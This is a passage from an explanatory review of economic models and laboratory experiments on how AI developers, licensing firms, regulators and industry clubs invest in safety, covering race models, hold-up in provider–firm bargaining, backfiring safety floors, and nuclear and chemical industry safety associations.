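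Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. A parameter $\theta$ measures how much harder. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it raised to the power $\beta$, and safety with its own share raised to the power $\alpha$. When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if

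$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes. Its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% if $\theta$ is 2, but rise by 19% if $\theta$ is 0.5. So if powerful systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing for everyone makes a disaster more likely unless developers shift a larger share of it to safety.

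In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies are riskier, and helping a developer only slightly more careful than its competitors often reduces safety. A government would have to be quite sure which developer was much more careful. The model also leaves out what that developer might do with its dominance afterwards.

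### When developers can cooperate

The most useful account of what would help developers escape a race is still *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and developers that do so can still compete on everything else. Let $a$ be a developer's payoff if both cooperate, $b$ if only it does, $c$ if only the other does, and $d$ if neither does. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability $p$, it should cooperate when

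$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

In the evolutionary race, the trust this requires depends on the risk of disaster. At a 60% risk, no amount of trust is enough. At 70%, a developer must be at least 81% confident that its competitor will be safe, and at 90%, at least 17% confident.

Developers can also change the payoffs. Cooperation becomes easier if it benefits both sides more, if a careful developer loses less when others cheat, if cheating brings smaller gains, or if a race would be worse for everyone. Liability and regulation penalize carelessness, which reduces the gains from cheating and makes a race worse for everyone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't compete by abandoning safety. Repeated dealings help too, since a developer that cheats can expect others to retaliate later.

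In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise would reduce the pressure on a leader to hurry. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, so a leader couldn't rely on it heavily.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, unlike most of the modellers, question whether AI development fits the usual model of a race. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and being first is often worth less than it seems. The race may also have no end, with developers continually working to stay ahead. These possibilities make cooperation more likely than models of a single race suggest.

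### Users and bystanders in the race models

| Model | Can a developer withhold the safety? | Who bears the disaster? | Do users appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Every team | No |
| Han and colleagues, 2019 race | Nothing to withhold in the main version; no if competitors share the loss | The unsafe developer, or competitors too | Only as a fixed market that rejects a product if it learns the product is unsafe |
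| Han and colleagues, 2021 commitments | Signatories withhold their restraint from non-signatories | The unsafe developer | Only as a fixed market |
| Bova and colleagues | No | Every developer | No, but good causes receive donations |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | Every developer | No |
| Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Partly: customers pay for safer products, but outsiders benefit too | Developers, users and the public | Yes, with limited information |

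None of the five formal models has users who choose between a safer product and a more capable one, or includes bystanders' losses in its objective function. A developer in these models can earn almost nothing from being careful unless it also finishes first.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review whose first author also led the evolutionary race papers, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races. They say open and proprietary models may instead continue to coexist, with different specialities and prices. They also say the literature neglects users' trust, which affects whether a bank or a hospital adopts a system. One question they leave open is whether shared safety tools would make developers more willing to invest in risky capabilities.

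Adding customers to the model could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they can tell which developers are careful. If they can, a careful developer might fall behind in capability and still keep its sales. Otherwise, the developer that cut corners would win both the race and the customers.

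## Supply-chain models in which safety is sold with the AI model

Many businesses license an AI model from a developer and build a product on it. Tsoy's model centres on these businesses. His example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same AI model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a fine. A safer AI model is therefore worth money to the agencies, and the developer, which Tsoy calls the provider, can charge them for it.

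### The provider and the firms that license its model

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much safety work of its own to add. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers. Only the firms face fines and reputational damage from accidents, on the grounds that the provider doesn't fully control how they adapt its model.

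Safety work here means collecting training data, such as examples of questions the chatbot should decline. Firm $i$'s cost per unit of output is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k_i$ is the firm's own. The constant $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ is what accidents add if nobody does any extra safety work. A larger $\beta$ means that data reduces accidents faster. The provider's data is more general than the firm's, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well it transfers to the firm's task. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 16 units from the provider do as much as 4 from the firm. Because $n$ includes one unit for the safety the model starts with, the provider pays $\lambda_p(n-1)$. The firm pays $\lambda k_i$.

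The provider's data resembles a club good because it improves every licensed chatbot, while an agency without a licence gets no benefit from it. The provider also bargains with each firm separately, so it doesn't shut out firms that value the model less, whereas a seller that sets one price might.

A firm's own data benefits only that firm, which collects

$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

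Here $A$ is how much the firm's profit falls when its cost per unit rises by 1. The firm has a target, $k_m$, and collects whatever the provider hasn't already supplied.

Suppose the firms pay a subscription, which covers the cost of running the model plus a fixed sum. With $m$ firms, the provider chooses

$$n^* = \max(1,\; \min(n_s, n_b))$$

$$n_s = \left(\frac{m\phi\rho\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}, \qquad n_b = \left(\frac{m\phi\rho\beta bA}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1+\rho\beta)}$$

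The provider's bargaining power, $\phi$, is the share of each firm's gain from the licence that the provider receives. The level $n_s$ applies while the firms still collect data themselves, and $n_b$ applies once the provider supplies so much that they stop.

### Why bargaining leaves the provider short

In an example with eight firms, data costs 1 per unit for everyone, $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5, $\beta$ is 1, and each firm's target is 10 units. The provider chooses $n = (8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)^2 = 4$. This is worth 2 units to each firm, so each firm adds 8 more to reach its target.

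If the provider collected one more unit, each firm could collect about a quarter of a unit less, which would save the eight firms 2 in total. The provider would receive half of that saving through higher fees, just enough to cover the cost of the extra unit. If all nine companies chose $n$ together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole saving and choose 16. Going from 4 to 16 would cost the provider 12 and save the firms 16, but the provider's fees would rise by only 8.

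The provider gets so little because it spends the money before it negotiates. Once the data exists, a firm can ignore what it cost when bargaining over the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The firms could promise in advance to pay for the extra 12 units, but it's hard to write a contract on the safety of a model that nobody has trained yet. Each firm would also prefer the other seven to pay.

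| Provider's share of the gain | Provider's level, $n$ | Each firm adds | Total spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 9 | 72 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 67 |
| 75% | 9 | 7 | 64 |
| 100% | 16 | 6 | 63 |

The chatbots have 10 units of safety in every row, so the provider's underinvestment in this example wastes money without making anyone less safe. A provider with all the bargaining power would choose the joint optimum, but it would keep the entire gain, so the firms would be no better off than without a licence.

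Underinvestment does reduce safety once the firms stop collecting data. In the example, they would stop by the time there are 40 firms, if not sooner, because the provider's data would then be worth 10 units to each. The provider alone then sets the level of safety. If it receives half of each firm's gain, it always provides less safety than would be best for the companies and their consumers together.

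Safety also falls if the firms can't do the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the businesses adapting a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. If none of the eight firms could collect data, the provider would do much more, raising $n$ to about 34, but each chatbot would have only 5.8 units of safety instead of 10.

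Competition between providers doesn't solve the problem in Tsoy's model. A rival's offer gives a firm a better alternative and so lowers the fee, but it doesn't change how much the firm gains from one more unit of its provider's data. So the provider still chooses 4 units. If the firms instead used a free, downloadable model with the same starting level of safety, each would collect 9 units itself. The chatbots would be equally safe, but the data would cost 72 in total.

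### Why competing firms overinvest

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. It counts all those customers as a gain, although they have only moved between agencies. The race models give the opposite result because a careful developer in them loses its lead.

How much the firms overinvest depends on how similar their products are, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At 0.5, cutting one firm's costs is worth 3.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. The firms aim for 10 units of safety each, but industry profit would be highest at 5.5. Because all eight make the same effort, none gains the customers it hoped for.

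Consumers benefit from this rivalry through lower prices. Tsoy adds their gains to the companies' profits and calls the total market welfare. By this measure, the best level in the example rises to 9.9, so the firms hardly overinvest. If the products were less similar, at 0.3, the firms would aim about 6% too low. More competition doesn't always mean more safety, because each firm's target falls as others enter the market and reduce its profits.

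The type of fee also affects how much safety the provider supplies. A fee for each token (a short piece of text that the model processes) raises a firm's cost of serving each customer, so the firm loses sales to its competitors. In the example, every dollar the provider collects this way costs the firm about $1.21. The firms can therefore afford to pay less, and the provider cuts its safety level from 4 to 2.7.

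### When a weak safety floor backfires

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the finished product. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the firms' target of 10 has no effect. A higher minimum makes the products safer and never causes the provider to do less for safety, though a very strict one could lead the firms to stop using AI.

If the government subsidized half the firms' data costs, each chatbot would have 14.1 units of safety, even though the provider would do no extra safety work. If it subsidized half the provider's costs instead, the provider would choose the joint optimum of 16, but the firms would cut back and each chatbot would stay at 10.

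Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a regulatory minimum for safety can make AI products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a provider and a single firm agree how to split their revenue before either works on safety. The provider raises safety to $s_0$ at a cost of $s_0^2$, then the firm raises it to $s_1$ at a cost of $(s_1 - s_0)^2$. Their revenue equals $s_1$. If they split it evenly, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

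Suppose a regulator now requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, and requires nothing of the provider. The provider can then stop doing safety work, knowing that the firm must reach 0.49 by itself to sell anything. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the firm's falls to about 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe. With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen floor could reduce safety by almost a quarter.

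In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the floor. The provider's share rises to about 88%, the firm earns nothing, and safety is again 0.49. They also prove that, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always some floor, set below the existing level of safety, that backfires. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the safety added, as in this example, but Laufer and colleagues expect it to extend to similar cost formulas.

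The two models disagree partly because their firms respond differently when a provider does less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 whatever the provider does. A provider that does less therefore has a less safe product and less revenue, unless a floor forces the firm to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms already make up the difference, because they collect data until they reach their target. A floor below that target therefore gives the provider no new reason to do less.

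The provider's incentive to do safety work also depends on when payment is negotiated. In Tsoy's model, firms agree on the fee after seeing how much safety work the provider has done, so a provider that leaves more work to them receives a lower fee. When a revenue split is fixed in advance, the provider can leave the work to the firms and keep its share.

Neither paper tests its model against real contracts. Tsoy's firms are probably more like a large bank that can examine a finished AI model and bargain over the price. A weak floor is a greater risk for a small company that accepts standard terms before the next version of the AI model exists.

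Laufer and colleagues also show that minimum safety requirements for both companies can help everyone. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Promises alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the other company could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The requirements make the promises credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

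Weak rules can also discourage the use of AI without making it safer. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a developer and a doctor who is liable if relying on a less accurate tool leads to the wrong treatment for disadvantaged patients. As liability rises, the doctor at first uses the tool less for those patients. The developer improves the tool's accuracy for them only once liability passes a certain level.

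### Why users stop checking

An unsafe chatbot damages a travel agency's reputation only if customers hear about it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when users rely on news reports. It mentions Google's AI search feature, introduced in May 2024, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread widely and Google changed the feature.

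In the model, developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media, careful or careless. Careful reports cost money and are usually right, while careless reports are free and no more accurate than a coin toss. As in the evolutionary race, developers and users each copy the most successful members of their own group. The table uses one of the paper's sets of figures, in which careful reports are right 90% of the time and cost 0.05, and making a product safe costs 0.2.

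| What users do | User's gain if product is safe | User's gain if product is unsafe | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Follow careful reports | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Follow careless reports | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Adopt nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

With these figures, developers profit more from safe products only if more than 62.5% of users follow careful reports. But once about 88% of developers are safe, a user does better by adopting every product and saving the cost of the reports. As more users trust products without checking them, unsafe products become more profitable and return to the market, until enough users suffer losses to make the reports worth buying again.

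A publisher can restrict a careful report on an AI model's safety to subscribers, but the pressure those subscribers put on developers protects every user. Users who never read the reports free-ride on those who do, so subscriptions will probably fund too little investigation.

A worse outcome than the cycle is a collapse in which every developer is unsafe and nobody adopts anything. With the figures in the table, the market cycles if half the developers are safe at the start, but collapses if only 45% are. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting points with cheaper safety and more expensive reports, and 38.6% ended in collapse. In simulations of smaller populations, where a few users and developers try new strategies at random, the market regularly recovered.

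In the main simulations, cooperation broke down altogether when careful reports cost more than about 0.35 or safety cost more than about 0.25, compared with a gain of 0.4 from a safe product. It also broke down when reports were inaccurate, and they had to be more accurate when either cost was higher.

In a newer model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, and trust is a decision to monitor less. The paper recommends making monitoring easier and warns that AI companies could otherwise shift more and more risk onto their users. Easier monitoring seems a better remedy than asking users to stay suspicious, since in both models a user can have good reason to stop checking.

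### Harm that the firms don't pay for

The media model includes only harm to the person using the product. Tsoy's measure of market welfare counts what consumers gain from buying a product but omits even the direct harm they suffer in accidents, which he adds in an appendix. If every accident that safety data could prevent harms consumers as much as it harms the firm, and nobody compensates them, the best level of safety in the example rises from 9.9 to 13.4, so firms that aim for 10 invest too little in safety. The finding that competition leads to overinvestment is therefore little evidence that firms are too careful for society as a whole.

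The same appendix describes an opposite effect. Safety data lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more, and accidents that no data can prevent become more common. If these accidents cause most of the harm, the best level of safety spending can fall. Restricting the product directly would make more sense than hoping that neglecting safety will make it too expensive to sell.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. New liability, however, can raise or lower the firms' target. Suppose it added 20% to the cost of preventable accidents. If the cost of unpreventable accidents cut the firms' margins by 10%, their target would rise from 10 to 10.4. If it cut margins by 20%, the target would fall to 9.8.

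Providers already face some liability in the European Union. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, to makers of defective software and components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, based on the economics of accident law, that any party without liability will invest too little in prevention. The provider in Tsoy's model is partly exposed to the cost of accidents even without legal liability, because accidents reduce what firms will pay for a licence. But this exposure exists only if firms have to pay for the accidents and can bargain over the fee. Victims who have no contract with either company cannot influence the fee this way.

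The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, and raising $b$ wouldn't be enough to include it. The formulas hold only when accident costs are small compared with the firms' margins, and they assume that accidents increase steadily with use. A single catastrophe could cost more than the provider and all eight firms are worth. They then couldn't pay for most of the harm, and the fees they negotiate wouldn't reflect it.

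## Laboratory experiments with and without exclusion

In the models so far, everyone works out which choice benefits them most and then makes it. Economists can test this assumption in a laboratory by paying people to play a simple version of the problem. They can also let players exclude each other, and see whether that makes everyone richer or only makes them contribute more.

### The standard public goods game

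Each of $n$ players starts a round with an endowment $e$ and chooses how much of it, $x_i$, to put into a group account. Player $i$ then earns

$$\pi_i = (e - x_i) + m\sum_j x_j$$

where $m$ is what every player gets back from each unit that anyone contributes. Because $m$ is less than 1, a player always loses money by contributing. Because $mn$ is more than 1, the group always gains.

In a game with four players, endowments of 10 each and $m = 0.5$, contributions of 10, 5, 5 and 0 put 20 in the account, which pays each player 10. The players earn 10, 15, 15 and 20, so the most generous player earns the least. Each player's satisfaction is their earnings minus the endowment, or 0, 5, 5 and 10. Each would have earned 20 if everyone had contributed everything, and 10 if nobody had contributed anything. The developers in the running example buy some safety for their own benefit, but a player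 who cares only about money contributes nothing in this game.

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) reports that first-round contributions in public goods games usually average somewhat over half the endowment and then decay. In the paper's own version, with 16 players and $m = 0.2$, contributions fell from 67% of the endowment in the first round to 31% in the third and 8% in the fifteenth and final round. Average earnings per round, on an endowment of 10, therefore fell from 24.7 to 11.8, whereas full cooperation would have paid 32.

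In an experiment by Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, contributions in groups of four fell from 40% to 18% over ten rounds. The experimenters then announced a second game that nobody had expected, and contributions jumped back to 40% before falling to 10%. This suggests that contributions don't fall only because players gradually learn that contributing loses money, since players who had learned only that would have had no reason to start contributing again. The players probably hoped that the others would cooperate this time.

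### Charging for admission

The simplest kind of exclusion is a required minimum contribution. In *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, Swope (2002) let players benefit from the group account only if they met this minimum.

Suppose the minimum in the four-player game is 6. If all four pay it, each earns 16, and a player who dropped out would earn only 10. But someone who pays while the other three don't earns 7, so nobody paying is also an equilibrium, and each player has to guess what the others will do. If two pay and two don't, all four earn 10. The payers gain nothing, and the other two go without a benefit worth 6 to each of them that would have cost nothing to provide.

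Swope found that exclusion raised contributions in most cases, but not always by enough to make up for this waste. When players failed to coordinate, exclusion could lower both contributions and total welfare. The results also depended on the size of the minimum contribution and on the return from the public good compared with keeping the money. A safety club could also reduce contributions by setting its minimum too high, since a developer willing to contribute 4 may contribute nothing if the minimum is 6.

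### Expulsion by vote

Cinyabuguma and colleagues put 128 Brown University students in groups of 16. After every round except the last, the players saw what each of the others had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved permanently to a second group, where the endowment was 5 instead of 10. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25, or about one US cent.

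Half the students played 15 rounds without expulsion and then 15 with it. The other half played with expulsion both times.

| Game | Contributions in round 1 | Contributions later | Average number expelled, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 8% in round 15 | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% in rounds 2–14 | 2.25 |
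| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10–13 | 1.25 |

The percentages for the games with expulsion cover only the players still in the original group. The expelled players soon stopped contributing because there were never enough of them to profit from it. With $m = 0.2$, a group needs at least six cooperating members to gain anything.

Expulsion greatly reduced a player's earnings. If three players have been expelled and the remaining 13 contribute everything, each member earns 26 a round and each expelled player earns about 5, half of what they would have earned if nobody in the original group had ever contributed. Even so, the average across all 16 is 22.1, nearly twice what players earned by the end of the game without expulsion. In the actual games, Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that average earnings, counting expelled players, were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion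 than in any of the four without it.

Part of the threat of expulsion came from the smaller endowment. A safety club can stop sharing its research with a company it expels, but it can't halve that company's budget. The experiment therefore combines exclusion with a penalty, a little like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, so it probably overstates the effect of exclusion alone.

The votes worked partly as warnings. Players who received some votes, but too few to expel them, usually contributed more in the next round, so the groups seldom had to carry out the threat. If all the players had been selfish and had known this about each other, nobody would have paid to expel anyone, and the threat would not have been credible. It seems to have worked because enough players were annoyed by free-riding, or believed that others were. Even a selfish player could then gain by voting for an expulsion,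 if the remaining players increased their contributions by more than the group lost from the expelled player.

Contributions collapsed in the final round, when players no longer faced a vote on expulsion. The drop was much smaller in other experiments, where players could talk to each other or where cooperative players ended up in the same group. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on a threat kept their players from learning to trust one another. This result is worrying for a safety club whose members are racing, because a developer that expects to win soon has little reason to care whether it will be a member next year.

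A follow-up experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed only one expulsion vote, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, players also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish those who remained. The threat of punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote. If developers respond similarly, a club would do better to review its members regularly than to vet them carefully only when they join.

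### Excluding whoever contributes least

In the experiment by Croson and colleagues, exclusion was automatic. Whoever contributed least in a round got nothing from the group account that round, unless everyone had contributed the same amount. The 272 participants, economics students in Valencia, played in fixed teams of four.

Suppose three players contribute 10 each and the fourth contributes 9. Each player's share of the account is 19.5, but the fourth player is excluded and left with 1, so the team earns 59.5 in total instead of 79. In a second version of the game, the other three split the excluded player's share. Each of them then earns 26, and the total stays at 79.

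The experimenters also varied how contributions combined. Players got back twice the average contribution under the additive rule, twice the lowest under the weakest-link rule and twice the highest under the best-shot rule. The table shows average contributions over 20 rounds, along with average earnings per player, calculated from the published results for an endowment of 10.

| What decides the payout | No exclusion | Lowest contributor excluded, share lost | Lowest contributor excluded, share split |
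|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% contributed, 13 earned | 88% contributed, 17 earned | 97% contributed, 20 earned |
| Lowest contribution | 22% contributed, 10 earned | 44% contributed, 10 earned | 77% contributed, 14 earned |
| Highest contribution | 35% contributed, 22 earned | 99% contributed, 20 earned | 94% contributed, 21 earned |

Under the additive rule, exclusion made players better off on average, even after counting what the excluded players lost. But it was wasteful, because contributions of 88% would have paid each player nearly 19 instead of 17 if everybody had shared in the account.

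Splitting the lost share removes the waste, but a safety club could rarely do this because it works only for rival goods, such as a pool of bonus money or a shared testing team's hours. Most shared safety research isn't rival, so the middle column is the better guide for it.

The additive result fits earlier experiments reviewed by Croson and colleagues, in which groups excluded people by vote, by a minimum contribution or by choosing their partners. They report that the possibility of exclusion generally increased contributions and efficiency, though the size of the gain depended on the rules.

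### When exclusion adds effort but not earnings

Under the weakest-link rule, excluding the lowest contributor doubled the average contribution, but players earned about 10.4 a round with or without exclusion. They could have earned 10 by contributing nothing. Even the rise in contributions might have been chance, because there were only six teams in each of these two versions.

Exclusion failed here because an excluded player's low contribution still limited everyone else's payout. If one player contributed 10 and a teammate contributed 2, the first player's payout was based on the 2, even if the teammate was excluded from sharing in it. Many of the high contributors soon gave up.

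The safety club that withheld its safeguard from a careless fourth developer had the same problem, and would have had to remove that developer from the game altogether. Croson and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Riedl and others that allowed something similar. Players under the weakest-link rule could choose whom to interact with, so an excluded player no longer held the others back. Efficiency rose a great deal, and many low contributors learned to contribute more. The equivalent for AI would be to keep an unsafe model off the market, which would usually require a government.

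Group size matters a lot under this rule. In the classic experiment, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid participants according to the lowest effort that anyone in the group chose, minus the cost of their own. Everyone did best if all chose the highest effort, but large groups quickly fell to the lowest, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest. Players in a large group know that one doubtful or confused person is enough to waste everyone else's effort.

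Four players already seem to be too many to reach the best equilibrium, at least when they can't talk. Varian had thought this equilibrium the likely outcome, but weakest-link teams of four fell far short of it, with the lowest contribution averaging only 13% of the endowment.

The best-shot results show most clearly why a policy shouldn't be judged by how much safety work it produces. Exclusion nearly tripled contributions, from 35% to 99%, but the highest contribution in each team, which was the only one that counted, rose only from 79% to 100%. Most of the extra contributions produced no benefit, and average earnings fell by about a tenth. Croson and colleagues report that efficiency rose from 81% to 86%, but they seem to measure it against the best outcome possible under each rule, and that outcome is worse with exclusion.

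If the same thing happened in AI safety, a club that ranked its members by research spending might push all of them to search for the same breakthrough. The club would do better to have one member do the research and the others help pay for it.

### Groups that choose their own members

In the expulsion experiment, everyone started in the same group. But developers would have to form their club first, and who can join matters. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which anyone could move to any group. The free-riders followed the cooperative players around, and the groups sustained little cooperation. In an experiment by Page and others, players instead ranked each other as possible partners, and the high contributors ended up together and kept contributing. This gave selfish players a reason to cooperate, so that the better groups would take them.

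Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, compared three sets of rules: free entry and exit, restricted entry with free exit, and free entry with restricted exit. The rules significantly affected individual behavior and group performance. In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) studied a public good that becomes crowded, so that groups could be too large as well as too small. Restricting entry raised average earnings for some participants. Among groups of the same size, members contributed more when entry was restricted. Among groups with the same average contribution, those with restricted entry suffered less from crowding and came closer to the best size.

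These results support the club model's claim that members should control admission when newcomers make them worse off. They provide less evidence about whether an AI safety club would admit the right developers. The players could judge a candidate by past contributions, but a club also has to worry about leaks, and a developer's record may not reveal that risk before a leak happens.

### From student groups to AI developers

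Student groups differ from AI developers in ways that matter more than the small stakes, which were about $25 a session at Brown and €16 in Valencia. One difference is that a group of 16 students can expel three members and still do well, while there are only a few leading AI developers. In the four-player game with $m = 0.5$, people gain from cooperating only if at least three take part, so if the group expelled two members, the other two would gain nothing by continuing to cooperate. A small club may therefore tolerate a free-rider, and a member that understands this can contribute less without much fear of expulsion.

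Unlike the players at Brown, developers can talk to each other. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe face-to-face communication before play as a powerful way to encourage cooperation, so in this respect the experiments may make cooperation among developers look harder than it is.

These experiments make exclusion look easier by giving every player the same endowment and the same return. AI developers have very different budgets. A small developer that spent everything it had on shared safety research could still contribute the least and lose access, while a large one kept access by spending a tiny fraction of its revenue. A club could rank its members by the share of revenue they spend on safety, but they would then argue about what counts as safety spending.

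The experimenters had no difficulty measuring contributions, because their computers recorded each one exactly. Croson and colleagues point out that their rule requires knowing only the order of the contributions, which is less information than a fixed minimum requires. But competition over rank can lead participants to sabotage each other's work to improve their chances of winning, as happened in two 2013 experiments they cite. A developer worried about its rank could similarly exaggerate its own safety work or withhold help from competitors.

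Companies also make decisions differently from individual students. The expulsion threat depended on people willing to pay a little to punish a free-rider, and a board of directors may be less willing to do that when the free-rider is a valuable customer or supplier. But delegating decisions need not prevent cooperation. Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, had groups elect someone to decide for them. The groups chose cooperative leaders, replaced those who did not bring about full contributions, and provided the public good in full, though in some cases a bare majority exploited the contributions of everyone else. The voters all belonged to the group that shared the good, whereas the users and bystanders who benefit from AI safety don't choose the leaders of AI companies.

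The biggest gap in these experiments is that an excluded player could not hurt anyone outside the game. At Brown, expelled players earned less, stopped contributing, and no longer affected the original group. A developer expelled from a safety club would keep selling its model, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Its users would then bear more risk, as would bystanders, who had no vote on the expulsion. To study this, experimenters would need to add people who can't contribute or vote but lose money when an excluded player does too little.

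## Safety associations in nuclear power, chemicals and other industries

Players expelled from the laboratory games soon stopped affecting the remaining players. Companies can't get rid of a careless competitor so easily, because customers, insurers and lawmakers may blame the whole industry for its accidents. American nuclear operators learned this in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They set up a joint safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

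### How one company's accident harms its competitors

Outsiders often can't tell careful companies from careless ones, so they treat them alike. When the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call a reputation shared in this way a "reputation commons". They cite earlier research in which a drug recall cut 50 competitors' share prices by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them.

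Barnett and King measured this effect in the US chemical industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, the worst industrial accident on record. Five years later, the American industry's trade association started a safety programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 smaller accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000.

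Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and after Responsible Care began it cost them almost nothing. The company that had the accident lost about 1% on average over the whole period. In an industry of ten equal companies, a loss of 1.1% each would cost the other nine nearly ten times as much in total as the company that had the accident. The nine therefore have a strong joint reason to police that company's safety, although each would prefer that the others did it.

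The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only 4% of the observations come from that period, which suggests about four accidents. But the rise after Bhopal fits what managers said at the time, and insurers reportedly became wary of anything to do with chemicals.

Responsible Care protected non-members as much as members from the effects of other companies' accidents. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere, but this extra loss disappeared after the programme began. Barnett and King suspect that members had reassured people by giving plant tours, explaining the risks in advance and responding together when something went wrong, but they didn't measure any of this.

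So an industry may be able to repair its reputation without becoming safer. If it does, an accident at one company harms its competitors less, and companies have less reason to police one another.

It is also puzzling that companies paid for a programme that protected non-members equally well. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found evidence that chemical companies took part to benefit the whole industry, rather than to gain something only participants received. The largest companies had the most to lose from a bad reputation, so this may be another case of large parties paying for a good that small ones also enjoy, as Olson described.

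### Paying for a label

Other programmes do offer members something outsiders can't have. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose main product is a label. Members pay for work that benefits the public, such as reducing air pollution, and in return can advertise their membership. The label is a selective benefit that many companies can use at once, though it wouldn't set any company apart if they all had it.

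A programme of this kind has to attract members and then make them do the work. Suppose the label is worth $V$ a year to a company, the work costs $c$, and a company that skips the work has a probability $q$ of losing the label. A company that does the work gains $V - c$, while one that skips it can expect $(1-q)V$. It therefore pays to do the work only if

$$qV > c$$

If the label is worth $100,000 and the work costs $40,000, the programme has to catch and remove at least 40% of those who shirk. A programme that never removes anyone would have to rely on members' consciences or peer pressure. Shirkers also make the label less valuable to honest members once outsiders discover them.

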